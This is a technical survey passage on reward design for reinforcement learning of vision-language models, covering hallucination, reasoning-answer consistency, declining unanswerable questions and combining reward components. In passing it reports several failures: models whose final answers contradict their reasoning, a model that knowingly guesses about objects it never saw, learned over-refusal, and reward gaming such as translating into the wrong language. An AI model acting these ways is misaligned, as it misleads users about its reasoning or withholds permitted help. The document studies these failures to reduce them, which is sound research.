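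A single score for a whole reasoning trace doesn't identify the faulty step. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) score each sentence separately for text-only models. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and attributed most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

Their theoretical argument concerns the noise in an answer-only reward. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, the variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Li and Ng state that this is extremely high when $p$ is small. In absolute terms, the formula gives the opposite: the factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. What grows is the noise relative to the average gradient,

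$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 10 when $p$ is 0.01. Most updates on a hard question are then zero, and a few are very large. The same expression gives the advantage of a correct rollout in GRPO, so the concern applies there too, although the proof uses a simpler algorithm that doesn't subtract the group's average.

They add that a model must keep its outputs varied to find rare correct answers, which raises the risk of false statements. They also argue that a model certain of a wrong answer gets no gradient to correct it. These arguments explain why training on hard questions is unstable, but they don't show that the instability produces hallucinations.

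Li and Ng's method, called FSPO, supplies feedback on every sentence. A verifier compares sentence $z_j$ with passages from Wikipedia and returns $f_j=1$ if they entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for a response with $N$ sentences is

$$R=R_{\mathrm{answer}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j$$

GRPO turns a rollout's reward into a single advantage that applies to all its tokens. FSPO then flips the sign of that advantage for the tokens in certain sentences. If the advantage is positive, it flips the sign for sentences that contradict the evidence, and if the advantage is negative, it does so for sentences that the evidence entails.

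Training with FSPO on 2,000 factual and 8,000 mathematical questions raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's accuracy on HaluEval-QA, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from hallucinated ones, from 48.0% to 83.0%. FSPO also outperformed two versions trained on the same data, one that rewarded only the answer and one that added the average of the sentence scores to the reward without reversing any signs. So applying the scores to particular sentences helped more than just adding their average to the reward.

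For images, one necessary change would be to use the image itself or a very complete description of it as the evidence. If a description doesn't mention a teapot, it neither entails nor contradicts a claim about one, so an invented teapot gets a neutral score.

The method would also need a separate check for inferences. FSPO tests whether the evidence supports a sentence, not whether the previous steps do. Given an accurate description of the cups, it would reject "there are three cups", which follows from the previous steps, and accept "there are four cups", which does not. The verifier would have to compare observations with the image, and inferences with the steps they rely on.

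### Crediting the words that lead to the answer

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COPO*, use neither a reference chain nor a judge. They score each token of the trace by its effect on the final answer:

1. The model answers eight times from the trace up to and including the token, and eight times from the trace just before it. The increase in the share of correct answers is the token's *sufficiency*, with decreases counted as zero.
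2. The program blanks out the token and has the model answer again. The resulting drop in the answer's score is the token's *necessity*.
3. The causal reward is 0.35 times the sufficiency plus 0.35 times the necessity.

If a token raises the number of correct answers from four to seven out of eight, its sufficiency is 0.375. If blanking it out also turns a correct answer into a wrong one, its necessity is 1, and its reward is about 0.48.

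Like the confidence gains in *PDCR*, this measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is valid. In the leap, the word "four" leads to the correct answer, so it probably gets a high score despite having no support. In the valid addition, "three" leads away from the correct answer and gets zero for sufficiency.

An earlier version, *Hacking Hallucinations of MLLMs with Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), normalises the scores during training, then adds to each token's advantage 0.3 times the sum of its own score and those of all later tokens. An early token therefore gets credit for useful words that come after it, which makes the token-level signal less precise.

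In the 2026 tests on LLaVA-1.5, adding the causal reward to three variants of GRPO lowered the share of captions with hallucinated objects, as measured by CHAIR, by 2.0 to 2.5 points, to just over 19%. It also raised the F1 score on POPE by 1.1 to 1.3 points. The earlier paper reports a CHAIR caption rate of 45.0% for the untrained model, so ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the reduction. For captions, the underlying reward also uses CHAIR's object classes, so training and testing apply the same rule, as in *VES-RFT*.

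The ablation study in the earlier version is less useful. In it, the caption rate of Qwen-VL fell from 46.0% to 42.8% with sufficiency alone, 43.5% with necessity alone and 40.0% with both. But the baseline, described as ordinary GRPO, has the same scores as the untrained model elsewhere in the paper. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the causal reward from that of training.

*ProcessThinker* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole steps in reasoning about videos. After each step, the model tries several times to finish the problem, and the step's score is the share of attempts that succeed. Any route to the right answer is accepted. On four benchmarks, average accuracy was 59.7% with this reward alone and 57.9% when combined with a reward for the final answer. A misleading step can still score well if the model recovers from it, and lucky guesses at the answer also raise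 the score.

### From a step's score to its tokens

*ProcessThinker* averages its step scores over the response, and *Genesis* also reduces its scores to a single number. Every token then gets the same advantage, as in *AutoRubric* (2025), which also scores reasoning with rubrics. A response with nine valid steps and one invalid step may still score well, in which case training reinforces the invalid step too.

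Averaging also dilutes errors in long traces. If valid steps score 1 and invalid ones 0, a single invalid step lowers the average by 0.2 in a trace of five steps and by 0.05 in a trace of 20. A model could raise its average by adding obvious steps, such as "four cups are four cups". An all-or-nothing verdict like SAIL-RL's prevents this but favours short traces, because each extra step adds a chance of failure.

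The alternative is to adjust the advantage of each step's tokens. The table shows how three rules would affect a valid and an invalid step in two rollouts, one with an advantage of +1 and the other with −1. The second rule applies the penalty that Min and colleagues use for perception errors to invalid steps.

| Rule | Valid, +1 | Invalid, +1 | Valid, −1 | Invalid, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advantage for the response | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
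| Small penalty on faulty tokens | +1 | +0.9 | −1 | −1.1 |
| Sign reversal, as in FSPO | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Only sign reversal updates both inferences about the cups in the right direction, assuming the verifier judges validity correctly. An odd side effect is that good sentences in the worst responses can receive the strongest reinforcement. A good sentence gets +1.5 in a rollout with an advantage of −1.5, but only +0.3 in one with an advantage of +0.3. Sign reversal also makes the verifier's mistakes serious, because a wrong verdict can reverse the update for a whole sentence.

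*Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) weights perception tokens by how much they depend on the image, and reasoning tokens by whether what the model perceived supports them. The weights change the size of each token's advantage but not its sign. An invalid step in a correct response can therefore receive less reinforcement, but never a penalty.

### The cost of judging steps

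SAIL-RL trains on 70,000 questions for three passes, with five rollouts per question each pass, for a total of 1.05 million rollouts. If the judge makes its three decisions about every trace in separate calls, training requires 3.15 million calls to a commercial model. Judging 20 steps one at a time would multiply the number of calls by 20. Because the reward multiplies the thinking score by the answer score, a developer could skip the judge whenever the answer is wrong without changing the reward.

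*RuCL* (2026) scores several criteria in one call to a judge. The judge receives the image, the question, the reference answer and the list of criteria, and returns a short explanation and a score of 0 or 1 for each. Li and Ng use a specialised verifier, HHEM-2.1, instead of a large general model. A program could check arithmetic directly, which would cover some of the sentences that Kancheti and colleagues leave out.

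Methods without a judge generate extra answers instead. For a trace of 300 tokens, *COPO* needs about 2,400 answers to measure sufficiency and another 300 to measure necessity. Guo and colleagues report a modest increase in training compute, from 62.0 to 73.6 GPU-hours, but they compute the causal rewards before optimisation begins, and the reported figure probably leaves out most of that work. The scores therefore also come from an earlier version of the model, whose mistakes may differ from those of the model in training.

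## Rewards for answers that follow from the reasoning, and for declining to answer

A model can reach one answer in its reasoning and then give another. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. Its reasoning trace concluded that the trailer was closer, but its final answer was the traffic cone, which was correct.

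An answer-only reward gives this response full marks, but would give none to a response with the same trace that answered "trailer", as the trace implies. Suppose that on some hard questions, a model's traces reach the right conclusion 40% of the time, while its first impression of the image and question is right 60% of the time. Answering from the trace then earns an average reward of 0.4, and answering from the first impression earns 0.6, so training favours answers that ignore the trace. Because every token in a rollout has the same advantage, training also reinforces the mistaken trace that precedes a correct answer.

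Cao and colleagues trained four Qwen models with rewards for the answer and format, and had GPT-5 compare traces with answers in about 719,000 responses from different stages of training. The mismatch between traces and answers persisted throughout training and often grew. When the two disagreed, the final answer was correct more often than the trace's conclusion, as one would expect from the example above.

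Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tracked the inconsistency rate, the share of responses whose trace doesn't support the answer, in *Prioritizing the Best*. When the reward depended only on the answer, the rate rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. In multiple-choice questions, the trace typically settled on one option and the answer gave the letter of another. In a separate comparison, training on text-only arithmetic lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.4%, while training on problems with images raised it to 8.2%.

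### GRPO-CARE

Chen and colleagues studied the problem in first-person videos of everyday tasks. Each question in their benchmark, SEED-Bench-R1, gives a goal, a video of the progress so far and a final frame, and asks what the person should do next. The correct option is what the person did next, and the wrong ones are other actions from the same video. The tests have three levels, with 2,432 questions from the same source as the training videos, 923 from new kitchens, and 1,321 that add new kinds of task, such as hobbies and work.

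The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 questions. After standard GRPO, GPT-4.1 judged that the trace adequately supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. To raise this rate, Chen and colleagues added a consistency bonus, which they compute in five steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses, and a program scores their answers.
2. Only responses with at least average accuracy stay in the running. If answers score 1 or 0, these are the correct ones.
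3. The reference model, a slowly updated copy of the model in training, receives the video, the question and the trace. The program averages the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the answer, and caps the result at 0.95.
4. The threshold is the mean of these values minus 0.01.
5. Each response at or above the threshold earns a bonus of 0.5 times its accuracy score.

Every ten steps, the reference model's weights move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones.

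Suppose three of four rollouts are correct, with likelihoods of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40. After capping, the mean is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.74, so the first two earn the bonus. Leaving out the format reward, the four rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, and the advantages are about +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The third rollout's trace supports its correct answer poorly, and its advantage is zero, so training no longer reinforces it but doesn't discourage it either.

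The likelihood is an imperfect measure of whether the trace supports the answer, because the reference model is also given the video and may assign the answer a high probability whatever the trace contains. Comparing responses to the same question removes part of this effect.

The method also drops the KL penalty. The table shows accuracy at the three levels, along with the consistency rate.

| Training | Familiar source | New kitchens | New tasks | Consistency |
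|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 40.1% | 31.3% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.2% | 46.3% | 42.7% | – |
| GRPO | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

GRPO-CARE raised consistency by 24.5 points over GRPO, but 12.1 of those points came from removing the KL penalty, as did 4.6 of the 6.7 points gained on new tasks. The table doesn't give a consistency rate for the untrained model, so GRPO's 57.9% rate doesn't by itself show that GRPO made traces less consistent. Jia and colleagues' measurements during training are better evidence for that.

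In another version, the reference model wrote its own answer from the trace, and the trace earned a reward if that answer was correct. This gave the highest consistency, 86.4%, but accuracy on new tasks was only 49.4%, which was not the highest.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that GRPO mainly improved perception, not reasoning. In one example, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning described someone hitting a ball from a tee, which never happened, while the GRPO model attended more closely to the ball. Their conclusion seems to conflict with the blind-training experiments, in which much of the gain did not require images. But their evidence is attention maps and individual cases, and they compare GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. Without a model trained on blank videos, they can't show how much of GRPO's gain came from better perception.

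### Ranking the correct rollouts

Instead of measuring likelihoods, Jia and colleagues have a judge model rank the correct rollouts for each question by the quality of their reasoning. The judge looks for leaps, contradictions and missing justification, and can declare ties. If $K$ rollouts are correct, rollout $i$ ranks above $b_i$ of them and ties with $c_i$, its score is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i+\tfrac12 c_i}{K-1}$$

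A correct rollout earns the usual 1 plus a ranking reward, which is its score $s_i$ minus the average score of the correct rollouts. Wrong rollouts earn 0. If only one rollout is correct, it earns 1.

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and the judge puts A first, B and C level, and D last:

| Rollout | Score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1.79 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 1 | +0.89 |
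| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each wrong rollout | – | 0 | −0.89 |

If all eight rollouts answer correctly, the one ranked last still has a negative advantage, so training discourages its reasoning. An answer-only reward would provide no training signal from that group.

Jia and colleagues compared this reward with several others on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the same training data, and tested on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Their main measure is accuracy minus the share of answers that are correct but inconsistent with the trace.

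| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer-only reward | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Reward model scores each step | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Judge scores each rollout alone | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Judge ranks correct rollouts | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

By this measure, almost all of the gain from the answer-only reward disappears. The ranking method improved both accuracy and consistency. On open-ended questions, it matched the answer-only reward's accuracy of 44.7% and had a lower inconsistency rate, 2.7% compared with 14.7%.

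The advantage of ranking over scoring rollouts separately is less certain. Other ways of converting ranks to scores gave results from 53.2% to 54.7%, and this 1.5-point spread is more than half of ranking's lead over separate scoring. Rewards varied 38% less across repeated rankings than across repeated separate scorings, but this may be partly because the ranking reward is always 0 for wrong rollouts.

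The ranking judge reads only text, so it can't catch false visual claims. The judge used for testing has the same limitation and sometimes reports a false contradiction when the answer is a letter whose meaning appears only in the image.

### Coherent and wrong

In the photograph of one blue cup and three white ones, a model might write, "One cup is white and three are blue, so the white cups don't outnumber the blue ones," and then answer no. The answer follows from the trace, but both are wrong.

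If every coherent rollout earns a bonus, training can reinforce this misreading. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are wrong, but two are coherent and earn 0.5 each. Those two have advantages of +1, as large as two correct rollouts would have in an ordinary group. If only correct rollouts can earn the bonus, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO-CARE and the ranking method both restrict their bonuses this way, while Kancheti and colleagues treat consistency as a constraint on training.

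Cao and colleagues instead give a consistency reward to every rollout. A small classifier takes the question, trace and answer, and estimates whether the answer follows from the trace. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reward lowered the inconsistency rate on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, from 16.3% to 3.4%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.6%.

On MathVision, the share of responses that were consistent but wrong rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. Most of this increase probably has a cause other than the misreading problem. The share that were wrong and either inconsistent or unusable fell from 59.2% to 29.8%, and the researchers capped mathematical responses at 512 tokens, so many of the baseline's responses may have been cut off.

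When GPT-4o-mini replaced the classifier as the scorer in training for spatial questions, the inconsistency rate fell from 7.4% to about 6%. But accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 75.3%, and the share of responses that were consistent but wrong rose from 19.0% to 22.1%. The more consistent model was less accurate than the answer-only baseline, which had no consistency reward and scored 77.8%.

If only correct rollouts can earn the bonus, it provides no help on questions the model always gets wrong. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a true description, since a coherent trace that miscounts the cups can still reach the correct answer and earn the full bonus.

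### Questions with a false premise

If a user asks for the colour of a teapot that isn't in the photograph, the model should point out that there is no teapot. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Prompts Override Vision* with a benchmark called HalluScope, which is unrelated to the detector of the same name. They asked about objects that would fit the scene but were absent. When asked directly whether such an object was present, Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly 85% of the time. When a question assumed the object was there and asked about a detail of it, the model rejected the premise only 58% of the time, so it often accepted a premise that it could have recognised as false.

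Newer models do better on this test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 64% of the false premises, and a model from the Qwen3-VL family rejected 82%.

Models also guess when they have not seen the evidence. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), models explore a scene and then answer questions about it, some of which they should decline. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84.1% of the unanswerable questions. Claude Opus declined none, yet had the best total score for exploration. In 37.4% of its episodes, it noted that it had never seen an object but answered anyway, as in "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". Guessing was the better strategy because declining an answerable question scored nothing.

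Training in reasoning doesn't always make models worse at declining to answer. On the long videos of *VirtueBench* (2026), reasoning models usually declined more accurately than their non-reasoning counterparts, but their accuracy fell more when the prompt no longer told them to answer honestly.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns $-c$ and declining earns 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns an average of $p-c(1-p)$. This is better than declining when

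$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, a model that is right 40% of the time loses an average of 0.2 per guess, so it does better by declining. Declining is reasonable if the photograph is too blurred to answer from. But if the photograph is clear and the model isn't good at counting yet, it will over-refuse. Once it stops answering such questions, it also produces no correct rollouts that GRPO could use to improve its counting.

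A developer who knows which training questions are unanswerable can reward refusals directly. Suppose a refusal earns 1 on an unanswerable question and $-f$ on an answerable one, a correct answer earns 1, and every other response earns 0. Let $u$ be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and $p$ the chance that the model's answer is right if it is answerable. The average rewards are

$$\text{answer: }(1-u)\,p\qquad\qquad\text{decline: }u-(1-u)f$$

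If half the questions are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, declining every time earns an average of $0.5-0.5f$ and answering every time earns $0.5p$. Declining therefore earns more when $f=0$, unless the model answers perfectly, but it averages 0 when $f=1$, so answering earns more. Over-refusal is most likely when refusing answerable questions carries no penalty, unanswerable questions are common and the answerable ones are hard.

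GRPO follows these averages only roughly because it normalises rewards within each group. If one rollout wrongly declines and all the others give wrong answers that score 0, the refusal gets the same advantage whether its penalty is 0.1 or 1.

### Rewarding a model for saying that something is absent

Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, trained models to draw a box around a described object, or to reply "There are none" if nothing fits the description. In half of their 2,000 training examples, nothing fit the description. They created these descriptions by making small changes to true ones, such as replacing "in front of" with "behind".

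The reward follows the second scheme above with $f=1$. A good box earns 1, a poor one earns 0 and a false refusal earns −1. When the object is absent, declining earns 1 and drawing a box earns 0. Two further changes address how GRPO learns:

- If no rollout declines, the program forces one to do so. Otherwise, every rollout for an absent object could earn 0, leaving the model nothing to learn from.
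- The program halves the advantages for absent objects. It does this after normalisation, so the change cannot cancel out as a change in the reward can.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Present objects located | Absent objects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Full method without halving | 60.9% | 74.5% |
| Full method, first stage | 69.0% | 59.5% |
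| Full method, both stages | 69.6% | 61.1% |

Halving the advantages did the most to prevent over-refusal. Multiplying them by 0.2 instead kept the original score of 73.6% on present objects, but the model then rejected only 19.6% of absent objects. Forcing refusals, which the paper calls essential, added only about one point to each score.

The overall score depends on the proportion of absent objects in the test, although Yang and colleagues describe a higher score as strictly better. Their test has three present objects for each absent one, which favours the full method. With equal numbers of each, ordinary GRPO would score about 68% and the full method about 65%.

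The second stage rewards the model for explaining its refusal. A bare refusal earns 0.2, naming the false detail adds 0.5 and naming the true one adds 0.3. For "the green cup at the left end", the model would have to mention that the cup is blue, not green, to earn the full reward. This comes closest to a reward for correcting a user's false premise, although the program checks only that the expected words appear in the explanation. The POPE score barely changed, from 83.6 before training to 83.7 after, so learning to reject false descriptions didn't noticeably reduce ordinary object hallucination.

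Methods without reinforcement learning have the same trade-off. Khayatan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B to prefer the grounded response in each pair. Its score on CP-Bench, another test of false premises, rose from 19% to 75% on questions about absent objects but fell from 88% to 70% on questions about present ones.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to decline when the image was blank or belonged to a different question. Across 15 training runs, the rate of unsupported answers on such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the share of valid questions refused ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs of the same model that differed only in random seed, so a single run is a poor measure of how much a method makes a model over-refuse.

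### Text that is too damaged to read

Models have more trouble with partly readable images than with missing ones. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), models declined to answer when evidence was absent, but tried to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence. When the image contains text, they can often fill in the unreadable parts from what they know of words and numbers.

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the KIE-HVQA benchmark to test this. The benchmark has 400 test questions about documents such as identity cards, receipts and prescriptions, with some characters blurred or covered. For part of the benchmark, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged whether each damaged character was still visible. According to the NeurIPS 2025 version, human experts settled any disagreements.

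The model must copy clear characters, mark partly hidden but readable ones while still including them in its answer, and leave a space for unreadable ones. On a food label with one digit covered, an untrained Qwen model gave the carbohydrate content as 54.1 grams, while the trained model marked the second digit as hidden.

For each part of the output, the reward measures similarity to the reference as

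$$s=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

where the edit distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The total is a weighted sum of this score for the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final text. The paper doesn't give the weights, and another of its formulas includes an extra factor for the number of characters of each kind.

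Take the word "Beautiful" with the "t" and "i" unreadable and the "e" partly hidden. Suppose the reference for the final text has a space for each unreadable letter:

| Final text | Edit distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces for "t" and "i" only | 0 | 1 |
| "Beautiful" | 2 | 0.78 |
| Two wrong letters in place of "t" and "i" | 2 | 0.78 |
| Spaces for "e", "t" and "i" | 1 | 0.89 |

A correct guess earns no more reward than a wrong one, which removes the incentive to guess that an answer-only reward creates. Leaving out a readable letter reduces the reward as much as inventing an unreadable one, so the model does best to leave a space only when the letter is more likely than not to count as unreadable.

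The trained 7B model averaged 58.1% on the benchmark, compared with 30.2% for GPT-4o and 35.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 52.2%, so most of this lead came before reinforcement learning. Part of the lead may also reflect familiarity with the required format, since GPT-4o reads ordinary documents well but scored only 22.8% on clear characters.

The tests of the reward show more directly what each part contributes:

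| Training | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 49.7% | 57.3% | 49.7% |
| Reward for clear characters | 50.6% | 44.2% | 53.3% |
| Reward for the final text | 51.1% | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| All three rewards | 55.5% | 61.3% | 57.4% |

Rewarding only clear characters lowered the score on unclear ones by 13 points from its level after fine-tuning, while rewarding only the final text lowered it by three points. The model's handling of damaged text improved only when the reward scored that text separately.

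## Combining the components into one training signal

A training run may score each rollout for its answer, visual claims, reasoning steps and consistency. GRPO then turns those scores into a single advantage. Developers can add the scores, normalise each one before adding, use one score to switch another on or off, or change the weights during training. The method they choose can determine whether a component affects training at all.

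### Weighted sums

The simplest method gives each component $r_k$ a weight $w_k$ and adds them:

$$R=\sum_k w_k r_k$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's combined reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every weight therefore leaves the result unchanged, because the standard deviation doubles too. A single component's weight also cancels when the rollouts in a group score the same on every other component. Xiao and colleagues gave this as the reason the weight of their visual reward had little effect.

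*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an extreme case in language-model agents that earn an extra reward for predictions. In groups where every attempt failed, the extra reward supplied most of the variation. Changing its weight over a tenfold range left advantages at a magnitude of about 7 to 9, and training collapsed at every setting. The paper also proves that the extra reward stops contributing once all attempts in such a group earn nearly the same amount of it.

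When several components vary, the one with the largest spread dominates the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the components are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so the answer score has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the share of correct visual claims has a standard deviation of 0.04. With equal weights, the answer score's correlation with the advantage is almost 1, and the visual claim score's is about 0.08.

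In their translation experiments, the reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and the readability score varied more. When Llama-3.2-3B translated English into Japanese, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model sometimes wrote simple English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. For translation into Chinese, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

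Normalising each score separately reduced that share to 5.6%. Penalising outputs in the wrong language reduced it to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO and 0.6% with separate normalisation. Fixing the faulty component therefore reduced the share more than changing how the components were combined.

### Normalising each component separately

MO-GRPO and GDPO, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed at Nvidia, both normalise before they add:

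$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of component $k$ within the group. MO-GRPO sets every weight to 1. GDPO allows different weights and then normalises the advantages across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of components. PDCR applies the same idea to perception and reasoning steps. Vision-SR1 keeps a separate loss for each of its two passes.

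Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rollouts, each scored 0 or 1 on two components. The worse rollout scores 0 on both.

| The better rollout wins on | Total rewards | Advantages from the normalised sum | Advantages from separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| Both components | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

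The normalised sum gives the same advantages whether the better rollout wins on one component or two. Separate normalisation doubles them when it wins on both. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The version in the earlier examples would give 1 and 2 in place of 0.71 and 1.41. GDPO's batch step would rescale all the advantages but keep their ratio.)

Another of the paper's examples doesn't work. Three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives them all zero advantage. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised components are exact opposites and cancel. Unequal weights would prevent the cancellation, but they would also make the totals differ under GRPO.

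Separate normalisation is still a weighted sum. Its effective weights are $w_k/\sigma_k$, so they change from group to group, and a component gains influence when its scores are close together. Suppose four rollouts have these scores, with equal weights:

| Rollout | Answer | Share of visual claims correct | Normalised sum | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, better description | 1 | 0.9 | +1.09 | +2 |
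| Right answer, worse description | 1 | 0.8 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, better description | 0 | 0.9 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, worse description | 0 | 0.8 | −1.09 | −2 |

With separate normalisation, training no longer reinforces the right answer with the worse description, as a grounding reward is meant to ensure. It also no longer discourages the wrong answer with the better description, because a difference of 0.1 in the visual score now counts as much as getting the answer right.

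The last column would be the same if the visual scores were 0.81 and 0.80. A judge model could easily produce a gap of 0.01 by chance. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's updates become noisier as the spread of rewards in a group shrinks, and normalising each component separately exposes them all to the same problem. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a poor choice when some reward models are less reliable than others. They also got similar results by fixing each score's mean and standard deviation before training, which suggests that a sensible scale matters more than normalising within each group. Fixing these values would also keep a gap of 0.01 small.

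The experiments are mixed, and most involve no images. In Liu and colleagues' tests of tool use, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Keeping the ordinary sum but not dividing by its standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy, and the model never learned the format.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO, GRPO and its own method on programming problems with seven reward components. GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at three of four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. The paper's own method scored 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO. It keeps the ordinary weighted sum but divides by the square root of the summed correlations between components, so a component with a large scale can't dominate the divisor.

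For images, the closest test is *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a captioning method developed at Apple. It separately normalises scores for a caption's precision, coverage of a reference caption and fluency. Fluency counts only if the caption's length is within a set range of the reference's, which discourages padding and omissions. The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, from 43.3 to 50.8, and its score for answering questions from captions from 70.0 to 75.0. A rival method, CapRL, reached 82.6 on those questions, but its captions were more than twice as long and did worse in a test of overall preference. The paper reports that separate normalisation beat ordinary GRPO, but the gains over the untrained model also reflect the new rewards.

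### Gates

In a weighted sum, a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. A gate prevents this by rewarding one component only if another is good enough. The table compares three rules on four rollouts. The weights, in rules that use them, are 0.8 for the answer and 0.2 for the description.

| Rollout | Weighted sum | Description counts only if the answer is right | Answer multiplied by description |
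|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accurate description | +1.21 | +1.21 | +1.73 |
| Right answer, invented teapot | +0.73 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer, accurate description | −0.73 | −0.99 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer, invented teapot | −1.21 | −0.99 | −0.58 |

Making the description score depend on the answer protects accuracy, because the model gets no reward for a good description if its answer is wrong. But it still reinforces the invented teapot. Multiplying the two scores discourages the teapot, much as the gates in PaLMR and PEARL do.

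Multiplying the rewards also makes successful rollouts rarer. If 30% of rollouts have a correct answer and half of those also have an accurate description, a group of five has an 83% chance of containing a correct answer but only a 56% chance of containing a rollout that gets both right. In the remaining groups every rollout scores zero, so the model learns nothing from them. A judge that wrongly rejects an accurate description also does more damage with a product than with a weighted sum, because the error cancels the reward for the answer too.

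*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplying the components is equivalent to a gate when correctness is either 0 or 1. When the main score is continuous, multiplication acts as a soft gate. In the paper's tests with a continuous score from a reward model, fixed thresholds did worse than multiplication and made responses too short.

The best evidence for gates comes from a case in which weights failed to set priorities. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many responses were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The researchers then paid the length reward only for correct answers. These are the results on AIME, a mathematics competition:

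| Length reward paid for | GRPO, accuracy | GRPO, too long | GDPO, accuracy | GDPO, too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short response | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short, correct responses | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The untrained model had an accuracy of 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses were too long. Only combining a gate with separate normalisation improved on that accuracy. A reward for precise visual claims could cause a similar problem, because a model can learn to make a few safe claims much sooner than it can learn to answer hard questions.

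*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, is more negative about GDPO. None of its four attempts at separate normalisation beat a single reward that gated the other components behind correctness. The book's explanation is that normalising every component alike dilutes the correctness signal. But one attempt was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory, so software problems may partly explain the failure.

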